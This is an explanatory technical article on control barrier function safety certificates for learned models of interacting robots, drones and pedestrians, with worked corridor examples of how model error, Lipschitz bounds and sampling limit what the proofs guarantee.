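# Safety Certificates for Learned Models of Interacting Agents: What They Prove When the Model Is Only Approximate

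## What a safety certificate proves, and on what conditions

A safety certificate is a mathematical object, usually a function of a system's state, that satisfies a set of conditions which together imply that the system never enters a dangerous state. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a mobile robot, it includes the position and speed of the robot and of whatever moves around it. A certificate covers every run that begins in a permitted starting state, for all future time, whereas testing covers only the runs carried out. Control engineers have built certificates for cars, drones, walking robots and groups of robots, and some researchers propose extending them to AI agents.

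*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics of safety certificates to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the condition under which a moving system stays inside a given set. In the 2000s, researchers trying to verify computer-controlled machines arrived at much the same condition, and later work adapted it to systems whose controller the engineer can choose.

A safety proof starts from equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for pedestrians, so engineers fit a predictor to recordings of people and carry out the proof as if the predictor were exact. How much the proof establishes about real pedestrians depends on how wrong the predictor can be.

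### The barrier conditions

Take a robot and a pedestrian in a corridor. Write d for the gap between them in metres, and count any gap below 1 m as dangerous. The barrier function is h = d − 1, which is positive when there is room to spare, zero at the limit and negative in danger. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, define safety for whole fleets in the same way, as a minimum distance between each agent and those it can observe. They give three conditions for a barrier function:

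- Start: h is at least zero in every starting state.
- Danger: h is negative in every dangerous state.
- Rate: wherever h is at least zero, the rate of change of h plus α times h is at least zero.

Here α is a positive number that the engineer picks. (In the general theory it can be any strictly increasing function of h that equals zero when h does. Some works also flip the sign of h, which changes nothing of substance.)

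The rate condition keeps the robot and the pedestrian apart by limiting how fast the gap between them can close. If the robot moves towards the pedestrian at speed v and the pedestrian moves towards the robot at speed w, with negative values for backing away, the gap closes at v + w, so the condition becomes v + w ≤ α(d − 1). Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the pedestrian walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s. At a gap of 5 m, the two may approach each other at up to 2 m/s, so the robot may advance at up to 0.8 m/s. At 3.4 m, the limit equals the pedestrian's speed of 1.2 m/s, so the robot has to stop advancing. At 1 m, the limit is zero, so the robot has to back away at 1.2 m/s or faster.

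This keeps the gap above the limit forever because the gap changes continuously. To become negative, h would first have to reach zero, where the rate condition prevents it from falling. Away from the limit h may shrink, but no faster than exponentially, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). A robot that starts 5 m away still has an h of at least 1.47 after two seconds and 0.027 after ten, so it can come within 3 cm of the limit without crossing it. This property is called forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts inside the set of states where h ≥ 0 never leaves it. Since every dangerous state lies outside that set, the system is safe. Some earlier versions of the theory did not allow h to fall anywhere, which would stop the robot in the corridor from ever approaching anyone. Ames and colleagues describe that requirement as stronger than necessary.

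A filter usually enforces the rate condition. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to change the navigation software's requested command as little as possible while satisfying the inequality. This works only if some available command satisfies the inequality. For example, a robot that reverses at 1 m/s at most cannot hold the limit against a pedestrian who keeps coming at 1.2 m/s. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes controlled invariance, which means that some controller could keep the state inside the set, from forward invariance, which means that the controller in use does so.

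The theorem also requires that the controller's output vary smoothly enough with the state for the equations to have exactly one solution from each starting point, and that h not be flat at the boundary of the set. The function d − 1 meets the second condition because its slope is 1 everywhere. A failed search for a barrier function does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the system may be safe for reasons that the search missed.

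### Lipschitz constants

"Smoothly enough" has a standard measure. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of f if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|.

Suppose the pedestrian's walking speed depends on the gap, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 m/s per metre, and we have measured a speed of 1.2 m/s at a gap of 3 m. At 3.2 m the speed must then be between 1.1 and 1.3 m/s, even though we have no measurement there. At 5 m it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2 m/s, a range too wide to be of much use.

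A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, and a local one holds on a stated region. For example, a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² from speed s needs s²/4 metres to stop. The Lipschitz constant of that formula is 1 for speeds up to 2 m/s (each extra m/s adds at most 1 metre of stopping distance) and 5 for speeds up to 10 m/s. Over all speeds the formula has no Lipschitz constant, because the curve keeps getting steeper. Local constants are often much smaller than global ones and so give tighter results, but they no longer apply once the system leaves the region. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant on any region that contains the jump.

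These constants matter because the rate condition has to hold at infinitely many states and an engineer can check only finitely many. Suppose the engineer computes the left-hand side of the condition at gaps spaced 0.2 m apart, never finds a value below 0.3, and knows that the left-hand side has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Every gap in the range is within 0.1 m of a checked one, so the value can drop by at most 0.2 between checks and stays above zero. With a spacing of 0.4 m, the value could drop by 0.4, so the check no longer guarantees that it stays above zero. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of this argument and notes that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The check therefore takes little computation for a corridor with one pedestrian but a great deal for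 a crowd.

When the equations are known, a solver can sometimes replace the grid. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), language models propose barrier functions, and a program tests each candidate on 5,000 sample points, discarding it if any point fails. The program then uses a solver to search all states for a counterexample to each remaining candidate. Only the solver's search supports a claim that the barrier conditions hold everywhere.

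### A learned model of the pedestrian

The robot's speed v is under the engineer's control. The pedestrian's speed w is not, and the rate condition contains both. Qin and colleagues meet the same difficulty: part of the rate of change of h depends on how the neighbouring agents behave, and they have no explicit formula for it. (They evaluate the term during training and represent h itself by a neural network.)

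A learned model fills the gap with a predictor fitted to data. Given the distance and the robot's speed, it returns a predicted walking speed. The prediction is approximate because the recordings are finite and the inputs omit things, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone. People also react to the robot, and then to its reaction to them. Recordings made around a different robot may not capture this mutual adjustment, which is called the social dynamics of the system. An error bound is the largest difference allowed between prediction and truth over a stated region, for example 0.3 m/s for distances between 1 and 10 m.

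An error of that size is enough to break the certificate. Suppose the model predicts that the pedestrian walks at 0.9 m/s, but the actual speed is 1.2 m/s. At the 1 m limit, the filter makes the robot back away at 0.9 m/s, so the gap keeps closing at 0.3 m/s. If the error persists, and the robot always moves forward as fast or backs away as slowly as the filter permits, the gap settles at 0.4 m. The proof is still correct for the modelled pedestrian. Engineers can add a margin to the rate condition, but they need the error bound to know how much to add. Samari and colleagues report that the mismatch between an identified model and the true system is still difficult to quantify, and that methods for fitting nonlinear systems still have notable limitations.

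### The guarantee as a conditional

The certificate guarantees that a system starting where h ≥ 0 never enters a dangerous state if three conditions hold. First, the true dynamics differ from the learned model by no more than the error bound at every state the system can reach. Second, the Lipschitz constants in the proof are no smaller than the true ones. Third, the barrier conditions hold, with enough slack for the error, at every state in the region.

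*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses the same structure as a formula for computer-controlled machines in general. A guarantee about the model, together with true assumptions linking the model to the world, implies a guarantee about the deployed machine. The mathematics establishes both the implication and the guarantee about the model, but not the assumptions. If an assumption is false, the certificate no longer gives any reason to expect safety, but this does not show that the machine is dangerous. A robot may still stay safe by luck or because a pedestrian steps aside.

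Researchers spell out some kinds of assumption more often than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and classified them. Properties of the chosen mathematical abstraction made up 35.5% of the labels they assigned, and the model's fidelity to the real system made up 14.3%. Human behaviour and the regularity of neural networks, which includes Lipschitz bounds on learned predictors, each made up less than 6%. The survey left out research on human interaction with such systems, so the figure for human behaviour probably understates what the wider literature contains, but this exclusion doesn't explain the low figure for neural networks.

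An assumption can also be stated explicitly and still be a bad one. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving controller that never brakes yet passes formal verification, because the obstacles in the model always move out of its way. In the corridor, the same error would arise from a pedestrian model that was fitted to unusually polite people and always predicts that they will step aside. The paper also describes assumptions so tight that the controller never has to act. It gives conditions that provably exclude both errors, but these concern how the parts of the model fit together, so they cannot show that real obstacles behave like the modelled ones.

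### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

The conditional above is deterministic, meaning that the gap never falls below 1 m if the assumptions hold. Many results for learned models are weaker and include a probability, which Samari and colleagues warn can mean two different things. It can describe randomness in the system itself, as in "the chance that the gap falls below 1 m within an hour is at most one in a thousand". It can also describe randomness in the data, since the engineer drew a finite random sample and another sample might have led to a different conclusion.

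Guarantees about sampling luck usually contain two numbers. One is the violation level ε, the probability that a freshly drawn state breaks the condition. The other is β, the probability that the sample was so unrepresentative that the claim about ε is false. For problems that engineers can solve by convex optimisation, with k adjustable quantities, a sufficient number of independent samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + k).

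With k = 11, ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, that comes to 4,964 samples. Tightening β to one in ten billion raises the number only to 6,806, whereas halving the violation level ε doubles it. No finite sample brings ε to zero by this route, and the remaining 1% of states may well be the ones where the pedestrian is closest. The Lipschitz argument removes ε, but it requires knowing the Lipschitz constant. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction regions from held-out errors, gives another kind of probabilistic guarantee under its own assumptions.

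### Three senses of "meaningful"

When people argue over whether such certificates mean anything, they are often using different standards.

Whether a certificate is true of the model is a mathematical question that a solver or a careful reader can settle. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that even theorems of physics are theorems about mathematical models of the world. The certificate for the polite pedestrian is true of its model.

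A certificate can be true of the real system, so that the gap in the actual corridor stays above 1 m. Some critics hold that no proof can establish this. Paulson recounts the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 argument that a program runs on a physical machine, so nothing proved about the program in the abstract can be guaranteed of the machine. Brian Cantwell Smith, as summarised by Peter Ladkin, argued that verification relates a system only to the model behind it, and that there is no theory of how the model relates to the world. Engineers in the field concede part of this. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), only measurements taken during operation can show whether a model represents its physical environment faithfully.

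A certificate can also be useful evidence that harm is less likely, even when it is strictly false. The robot that ended up 0.4 m from the pedestrian broke its guarantee, but a robot without any filter might have hit the person. Ames and colleagues give a reason to expect some benefit. If the rate condition also holds outside the safe set, it drives the system back after noise or modelling error has pushed it out. To find out whether the benefit is real, researchers need to count collisions and compare certified machines with uncertified ones.

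Paulson defends formal proof on roughly these grounds. He argues that Fetzer's objection works only against people who would give up testing, and that the people who build verified systems do not. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full correctness proof, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, and the timing. Paulson interprets the record as showing that bugs turn up in the unverified parts and not in the verified code. This is decent evidence that software proofs are worth having, but it applies only partly to the corridor, because many of the assumptions behind the seL4 proof concern hardware and code that engineers can test at leisure, while the corridor certificate depends on assumptions about how a stranger will walk.

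## How certificates are learned for many interacting agents

Work on learning certificates for whole groups began with the case in which every agent is a machine and one training process shapes them all. This case is easier because an operator can decide how every robot in a warehouse moves, which isn't possible with strangers walking in a corridor.

A single barrier function for the whole fleet soon becomes impractical as the fleet grows, because it takes every robot's position and speed as input. Qin and colleagues instead give each agent its own barrier function and its own policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into a command. Both are neural networks whose only inputs are the agent's own state and those of nearby agents.

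### One barrier function and one policy per agent

Let s be an agent's own state, o the states of its neighbours and u its command. The rate condition from the corridor becomes

∇ₛh · f(s, u) + ∇ₒh · ȯ + α·h ≥ 0.

The term ∇ₛh · f(s, u) is the rate at which the agent's own motion changes h. It contains f, the agent's equations of motion, which the method takes as known. The term ∇ₒh · ȯ is the rate at which the neighbours' motion changes h, where ȯ is the rate of change of their states. In the corridor, with h = d − 1, the two terms are −v and −w.

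Since ȯ depends on the neighbours' own policies and has no explicit formula, Qin and colleagues estimate the sum of the two terms numerically. They advance the simulation by a short time Δt, with every agent following its current policy, and compute

(h(t + Δt) − h(t)) / Δt.

The estimate includes whatever the neighbours did during that step. It is valid for neighbours that behave as they do in the simulator.

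Training then minimises a loss, a number that grows with the size of the violations in the sampled states. The loss has one term for each barrier condition:

- Start: max(0, γ − h) at sampled starting states.
- Danger: max(0, γ + h) at sampled dangerous states.
- Rate: max(0, γ − ḣ − α·h) at sampled states where h is at least zero, with ḣ standing for the numerical estimate.

The constant γ, set to 0.01, adds a small margin to the conditions, so that nearby states missing from the sample are more likely to satisfy them too. Suppose α is 0.5 per second and h falls from 0.50 to 0.46 in a tenth of a second. The estimated rate is −0.4 and α·h is 0.25. Their sum, −0.15, violates the condition, so with the margin this state adds 0.16 to the loss. Gradient descent can reduce that amount by reshaping the barrier function or by changing the policy so that the agent slows down. A further term, with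 a weight of 0.1, penalises commands that differ from those of a conventional controller heading for the goal. Without it, agents could achieve a low loss by standing still.

Every update to the policies changes which states the agents visit, so a fixed data set would soon be out of date. Qin and colleagues instead collect states by running the current policies, with random actions 5% of the time. They update the policy and certificate networks on these states, then repeat the process with the new policies until the loss converges.

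The number of neighbours also changes from moment to moment, so the networks convert each neighbour's state into a list of features and keep only the largest value of each feature across all neighbours. The output then does not depend on the number or order of neighbours, and engineers can copy networks trained with 8 agents into a fleet of any size.

After training, the policy may still produce a command that violates the rate condition. A correction step searches for a small change to the command that removes the violation, and stops after a fixed number of attempts. Unlike the filter in the corridor, this search can end with the condition still violated even when a suitable command exists.

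### What the tests showed

Qin and colleagues trained simulated drones in groups of 8 and then ran up to 1,024 of them in a maze and a tunnel. Their safety rate is the share of time that agents spend outside the danger set, averaged over agents. In the maze it was 0.9999 with 8 drones and 0.9956 with 1,024, which means that four or five of the 1,024 drones were in the danger set at an average moment. Without the correction step, the rate for 1,024 drones was 0.9741, with about 26 in the danger set. The correction step acted on 17% of time steps at that size, so the policy on its own was violating the learned condition about that often.

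According to the paper, the method cannot guarantee full safety. Conditions that hold on all the training samples can fail on states that training never visited, which the paper gives as the main cause of the remaining failures.

Qin and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the probability that a new trajectory violates the conditions, which tightens as the number of training trajectories grows. They acknowledge that the bound applies only to trajectories from the training distribution. In use, the controller's own actions determine which states come next, so the trajectories may follow a different distribution (a later section discusses this interaction-driven shift). Qin and colleagues argue that repeated data collection makes the difference negligible once training settles, and leave a systematic analysis to future work. Their argument is plausible for 8 drones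 in the training environment, but it does not extend to the headline tests, which used different environments and up to 128 times as many drones.

### A proof for any number of agents

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) shows that a proof about a certificate trained with 8 agents can carry over to 1,024 agents under certain conditions. GCBF stands for graph control barrier function. The proof for a 2023 version of the method covered only one fixed number of agents at a time.

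The graph has a node for each agent and for each point where a laser rangefinder's beam hits an obstacle. Each agent links to the nodes within its sensing radius. Only so many neighbours can fit inside that radius without colliding, so the barrier function needs a limited number of inputs however large the fleet is.

When a neighbour enters or leaves the sensing radius, h could jump, but the safety argument relies on h changing continuously. To prevent such jumps, the definition of a graph barrier function requires that a neighbour exactly at the sensing radius affect neither the value of h nor its slope. Under this definition, if every agent's h starts at or above zero and every agent satisfies its rate condition, no h ever becomes negative, whether there are 8 agents or 1,024.

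The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the agents' equations of motion and that both these equations and the commands are locally Lipschitz. It also assumes that no collision occurs in any state where every agent's h is at least zero. For simplicity, the paper gives all agents the same equations of motion, and it assumes a sensing radius long enough for an agent to avoid an obstacle after first detecting it. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets the definition. To check the requirement at the sensing radius, Zhang and colleagues plot how much weight the network gives to neighbours at various distances in recorded runs, and find that the weight approaches zero near the radius. This is good evidence about those runs, but it doesn't prove that the network meets the requirement in states outside the sample.

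GCBF+ also changes which states count as safe during training. A drone flying fast towards a wall may be unable to stop in time, even though it has not collided yet. The method therefore runs the current policy forward from a state, for 32 steps in most environments, and labels the state safe only if no collision occurs in those steps. When Zhang and colleagues cut the run to 4 steps in one environment, the safety rate dropped.

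The safety rate reported for GCBF+ is stricter than that of Qin and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. For GCBF+, an agent counts as safe only if it never collides during a run of 4,096 steps. After training with 8 agents, GCBF+ kept more than 80% of agents safe in simulations with over 1,000. Those tests added agents without enlarging the area, so crowding increased. In larger areas with up to 128 obstacles and simpler dynamics, over 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision.

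The paper also reports flights with Crazyflies, palm-sized quadcopters. Six of them swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, and all 8 additional trials with large fixed obstacles succeeded. These results rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. If the true collision rate were 9% per trial, 32 trials without a collision would still happen about one time in twenty.

Certificates like these may not hold for real fleets, for three reasons. Engineers may have checked the conditions only on samples, or they may have the wrong model of how the agent itself moves or of how the other agents behave. These problems have different remedies, and solving one can leave the others unchanged.

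### Conditions checked only on samples

A solver that searches all states for a counterexample would cover the states that sampling misses. For neural networks this search is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues describe formal verification of their GCBF+ networks as difficult, if not impossible.

In *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to make the search for counterexamples manageable by training a simpler network to reproduce the learned barrier function's outputs. They then used Marabou, a solver that checks properties of neural networks, to look for states where the simpler network's output had the wrong sign. They trained the original network further on these counterexamples and stopped when Marabou found no more.

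This proves less than the title suggests. The solver checks the copy, which may differ from the original on states outside the data used for copying. More seriously, the three properties in the search concern only the sign of h: at least zero on starting states, at least zero on a set of states with ample distances, and negative on dangerous states. The search omits the rate condition, so nothing prevents h from falling below zero. In the corridor, d − 1 has the right sign everywhere, yet a robot with a bad policy can drive into the pedestrian.

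Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, include the rate condition in the search. Their certificates also cover progress towards a goal, which adds conditions. Whenever the solver finds a counterexample, they add 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data, retrain, and search again. They tested this on simulated platoons, which are lines of vehicles that follow a leader. Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three followers and two hours for six, but ran out of time for 30.

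The paper reuses the networks from the platoon of three to certify platoons of up to 300 vehicles. The reasoning is that a vehicle whose dynamics and neighbours match those of an already certified vehicle should satisfy the same conditions, which is plausible because each condition involves only a vehicle and its neighbours. However, its theorem requires each vehicle in the new system to match a different vehicle in the certified one, so as stated it applies only to new systems of the same size or smaller. Extending the certificate from 3 vehicles to 300 needs a slightly different theorem.

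### A wrong model of the agent itself

A solver takes the equations of motion as given, so it cannot detect errors in them. In the Crazyflie flights, for example, Zhang and colleagues used the GCBF+ controller, which they had trained for an idealised vehicle that accelerates in any direction as soon as it receives the command, whereas a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. A laptop computed the ideal motion 50 times a second, and a conventional controller on board each drone tried to follow it. The flights were safe, but the theorem applies only to the idealised vehicle.

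In the same paper, a hand-written barrier function with a published safety proof achieved a safety rate just under 100%. The authors suspect the collisions occurred because the proof treats time as continuous, while the simulation moves in steps.

Zhou and colleagues allow for both kinds of error by requiring the rate condition to hold with a margin of

½·T·(L_h·L_x + L_ḣ)·M + L_h·ε.

The part that begins with ½ covers the time steps. T is the length of a step, M is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and L_h, L_x and L_ḣ are Lipschitz constants of the barrier function h, the dynamics and the rate of change of h. The last part covers the learned model's error, which is at most ε. In the corridor, L_h is 1, so an error of 0.3 m/s in the predicted walking speed requires a margin of 0.3 m/s, before any allowance for time steps.

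The weak point is ε, which Zhou and colleagues set to the largest error found on a grid of states. The error may be larger between grid points unless something limits how fast it can change, as the next section discusses. They also fitted their models to textbook equations for robots and vehicles, so their ε measures how far a neural network is from those equations, but not how far the equations are from a real vehicle. They list hardware tests, delays and disturbances as future work.

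Another approach needs no equations of motion. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that every fixed policy has its own barrier function. Let V be the lowest value that d − 1 will ever reach if all agents follow the policy from the current state. After one step, the states still to come were all included in that minimum, so the new minimum cannot be lower. V therefore never falls while the agents follow the policy, and the rate condition holds automatically. To learn V, the engineer only has to run the policy many times and record the lowest value of d − 1 in each run. Training alternates between estimating V and improving the policy, with a penalty for actions that violate the condition.

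In seven simulated tasks with 3 agents, the method kept close to 100% of agents safe, and it did about as well with 5 and 7 agents in the one task tested at those sizes. The mathematical argument applies to the exact V, but the network only estimates V from a finite number of runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to satisfy the conditions at every state through learning. "Unknown dynamics" in this work means that the engineer has no formula for the dynamics but can run a simulator at will, so any error in how the simulator represents the robot carries over to V.

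### A wrong model of the others

Qin and colleagues call their decentralised conditions a contract among the agents that keeps the whole group safe if every agent follows it. When GCBF+ finds a violation during training, gradient descent adjusts both the agent's own policy and the one its neighbours use, so the neighbours learn to make room. In operation, the rate condition holds if all the other agents follow the policy from training, according to Zhang and colleagues, but pedestrians cannot be assumed to follow it.

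The consequence is easy to calculate for a hand-written version of the contract. One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare with GCBF+ divides the rate condition equally between two agents. In the corridor, the two may approach each other at a combined speed of up to α(d − 1), so each of two robots may contribute half of that. If both comply, the gap never falls below 1 m. If one robot is replaced by a pedestrian who keeps walking toward the other at 1.2 m/s, the remaining robot can comply throughout and still be in a collision. With α at 0.5 per second, its share of the limit is zero at a gap of 1 m, so it may stand still there. At smaller gaps it has to back away, but even at the moment of contact it only has to retreat at 0.25 m/s.

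One rival method in the comparisons plans a safe path by assuming that every neighbour will keep its current velocity. Its success rate fell sharply as the number of agents grew, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to wrong predictions of the neighbours' behaviour. It was least safe in the environment where agents can change velocity instantly. GCBF+ avoids this difficulty because its neighbours run the same policy as in training. Some of its advantage probably comes from this contract and might shrink among agents with other policies.

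Objects outside the contract need separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier networks of Qin and colleagues do not distinguish cooperating agents from obstacles. A policy is overcautious if it treats everything as an obstacle, and it may cause collisions if it treats obstacles as cooperating agents. GCBF+ marks agents and obstacles differently. In one demonstration, a person carried a drone-sized obstacle among Crazyflie drones at up to the drones' own top speed, and the drones kept clear of it. The result is encouraging, but the theorem's rate condition has no term for an obstacle that a person moves at will.

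Extra distance can replace some of the trust. In *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers*, each agent has a probability β, at each time step, of making the worst possible move, which is straight towards its nearest neighbour. To keep the probability of a collision below p, the agents need an additional distance of

v_max · Δt · (log p / log β),

where v_max is the top speed and Δt the time step. If agents can move 0.1 m per step, β is 0.1 and p is one in a million, the additional distance is 0.6 m. The formula treats bad moves as independent from one step to the next. That may suit random faults in machines, but a pedestrian who walks towards the robot during one tenth of a second will almost certainly still be doing so in the next.

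The cooperative certificates of Zhou and colleagues couple the agents more closely. Each agent's h must change at a rate no lower than a weighted sum of its own h and its neighbours' h, with non-negative weights on the neighbours. When an agent is at its limit, its own h is zero. If its neighbours' h are all at least zero, the sum is too, so the agent's h cannot fall. But if one neighbour has already broken its limit and has a negative h, the sum can become negative, and the condition then permits an agent that is still complying to cross its own limit. A later section covers what remains of the guarantee when an agent breaks the contract.

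### Agents that are still learning

The proofs so far concern policies that no longer change. If agents go on learning in operation, each adjusts to what the others have just learned, and their policies may cycle or drift without ever settling. Czechowski and Oliehoek, in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, a conference paper from 2023, apply the idea of forward invariance to the learning process itself. The state is now the list of all agents' policy settings, x, and one round of learning changes it to

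x + γF(x),

where F is the combined learning rule of all the agents and γ is now the learning rate. A trapping region is a closed, bounded set of settings such that one round of learning from any point in it leads to a point in its interior. Learning that starts inside never leaves. If every combination of settings in the region is acceptable, nobody has to supervise the learning, even if it never converges.

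For small learning rates, it is enough to check the boundary. If the region is a box, F has to point inwards on every face. An algorithm can prove this when the Lipschitz constant L of F is known. It evaluates F at the centre of a face and checks whether F points inwards there by more than L times half the diagonal of the face. If so, F points inwards on the whole face. If F points inwards at the centre but not by enough, the algorithm cuts the face in two and repeats the test on each half.

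Czechowski and Oliehoek first apply the algorithm to two learners whose settings fail to converge from almost every starting point. It confirms that one box is a trapping region as long as the coupling between the learners is weak. Near the coupling strength at which confirmation fails, the permitted learning rate drops to 10⁻¹⁷, far too small for useful learning.

Their practical example is a simulated network of four road junctions. Each junction divides a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic and adjusts the split to reduce waiting. Each direction must always get at least 20 seconds of green, so the safe settings form a box in which every junction's setting is between 20 and 40 seconds. The learning rule depends on the outcome of a traffic simulation and has no formula, so they evaluate it at 125 points on each face of the box. At every point, the rule moved the settings inwards,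 and they conclude that learning that starts in the box stays there.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The paper calls the sampled version non-rigorous, and one of its theorems gives the missing condition, which is that the Lipschitz constant must be small enough, given the spacing of the points, to rule out an outward direction between them. That constant is unknown for the traffic simulator, so the sampling gap remains, this time in the space of policies.

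A trapping region also depends on a contract, because F contains every agent's learning rule. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could approve the learning algorithms of automated road users by checking that together they form suitable trapping regions. The authority would need to know every vehicle's learning rule and repeat the check whenever a manufacturer changed one. The computation grows exponentially with the number of settings, so the method suits a few junctions with one setting each, or large networks in which only a small final part keeps learning.

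## How a bound on model error becomes a safety margin

A certificate for a learned model is connected to the real system only through an error bound and a few Lipschitz constants. This section assumes that their values are correct. Later sections cover how engineers obtain them and whether people behave smoothly enough for such constants to exist. With these values, an engineer can calculate how much slack the barrier condition needs, how densely to check it, and how many steps ahead the model's predictions are still usable.

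### The margin

Let f̂(x) be the rate at which the model expects the state x to change, and e the error bound. The true rate of change is f̂(x) + r, where r is an unknown error no larger than e. The barrier function therefore changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h · f̂(x) + ∇h · r.

The engineer can compute the first term but not the second. However, if L_h is a Lipschitz constant of h, the second term lies between −L_h·e and L_h·e, so the true ḣ is at worst L_h·e below the computed value. Suppose the controller satisfies

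∇h · f̂(x) + α·h ≥ L_h·e.

The slack L_h·e is the safety margin. It keeps ḣ + α·h at or above zero for the true system, so the proof of forward invariance applies to that system.

In the earlier corridor example, the pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s, but the model predicts 0.9 m/s. With α = 1 per second, adding a margin of 0.3 m/s makes the robot stop advancing at a gap of 2.2 m instead of 1.9 m. At the 1 m limit, the robot backs away at 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 m/s, which matches the pedestrian's true speed, so the gap stops shrinking.

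Without the margin, the certificate fails, but only by a limited amount. The model's condition then guarantees no more than

ḣ ≥ −α·h − L_h·e.

Define η = h + L_h·e/α. The added term is constant, so η changes at the same rate as h, and substituting gives η̇ ≥ −α·η. This is the ordinary rate condition with η in place of h. A system that starts with η at or above zero therefore keeps it there, which means that

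h ≥ −L_h·e/α.

In the corridor, the right-hand side is −0.3 m, so the gap never falls below 0.7 m. At that distance the filter makes the robot retreat at 1.2 m/s, the same speed as at 1 m with the margin in place. If α is 0.5 per second, the intrusion can reach 0.6 m, which is why the gap in the first section's example settled at 0.4 m.

Requiring a margin of L_h·e in the rate condition is the same as requiring the original condition for h − L_h·e/α, so the robot behaves as if the keep-out distance had increased to 1.3 m. It keeps this extra distance even from pedestrians whose speed the model predicts perfectly, and it may be unable to pass them in a narrow corridor.

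A larger α reduces the intrusion, but it also lets the robot approach faster and so requires harder braking. A robot that approaches a standing pedestrian at the highest permitted speed must decelerate at α times that speed. At 2 m/s, that means 2 m/s² for α = 1 and 6 m/s² for α = 3.

The bound on the intrusion holds only if the error bound also holds in the strip just outside the safe set and the robot can carry out the commands that the condition requires there. If the error were 1 m/s and α were 1 per second, the permitted intrusion would be 1 metre, which would allow the robot and the pedestrian to touch.

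### Input-to-state safety

Engineers were adding buffers to safety limits long before they could calculate how large the buffers should be. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) describe cars that crossed the boundaries of narrow lanes because of small sensing errors, and flying robots that collided because of delays. They found no existing method for estimating the buffer needed.

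Their answer is a property called input-to-state safety. A set of states has this property if a slightly larger set is forward invariant, where the enlargement depends on the largest disturbance and vanishes when there is none. With the rate condition used here, the larger set contains the states where

h ≥ −ι(D)/α.

D is the size of the largest disturbance, and ι is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The bound on the intrusion in the corridor is the case ι(e) = L_h·e. Kolathaya and Ames consider disturbances added to the command, which make a machine do something slightly different from what was commanded. An error about the pedestrian does not act through the command, but it affects ḣ in the same way.

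Not every safe controller has this property. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity x must stay at or below 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²·u, where u is the command. With u = 0, x shrinks towards zero, so doing nothing is safe. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters the command when x = 2, x becomes infinite within 0.7 time units. The factor x² amplifies the disturbance, so no fixed number limits its effect on ḣ. Kolathaya and Ames then set u = −x², which pushes back hardest where the disturbance has the most effect. With that controller, a disturbance of size D can raise x to at most 2 + D²/4, or 2.25 when D is 1.

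The margin L_h·e can also be larger than necessary, because it counts the whole error as if it pointed towards danger. Only the part of the error that changes h matters. A 0.3 m/s error in the pedestrian's sideways velocity does not affect how fast the gap is changing at that moment. If the same error points 60° away from the line between the two agents, only 0.15 m/s of it counts. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) develops input-to-state safety for this projected error and directly relates the projected error that remains after learning to the loss of safety. *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) applies the same idea to walking robots. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same enlarged set to allow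 for disturbances in a humanoid's commands.

### A margin learned from other agents' movements

A single error bound for all pedestrians has to cover the most erratic one. In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) instead estimate a separate bound for each agent as the robot operates. Their work is an early use of learned safety margins with several agents.

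The robot starts with a simple motion model for each agent and records how far the agent's actual movements differ from the model's predictions. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with its uncertainty, uses these discrepancies to compute a region that should contain the next one with a chosen probability. Cheng and colleagues fit the Gaussian process's settings to recorded interactions beforehand. They draw a box around the region, and the filter looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for every discrepancy in the box and is as close as possible to the requested command. Optimising over the command and the worst-case discrepancy together is normally slow, but they derive a version that a robot can solve in real time.

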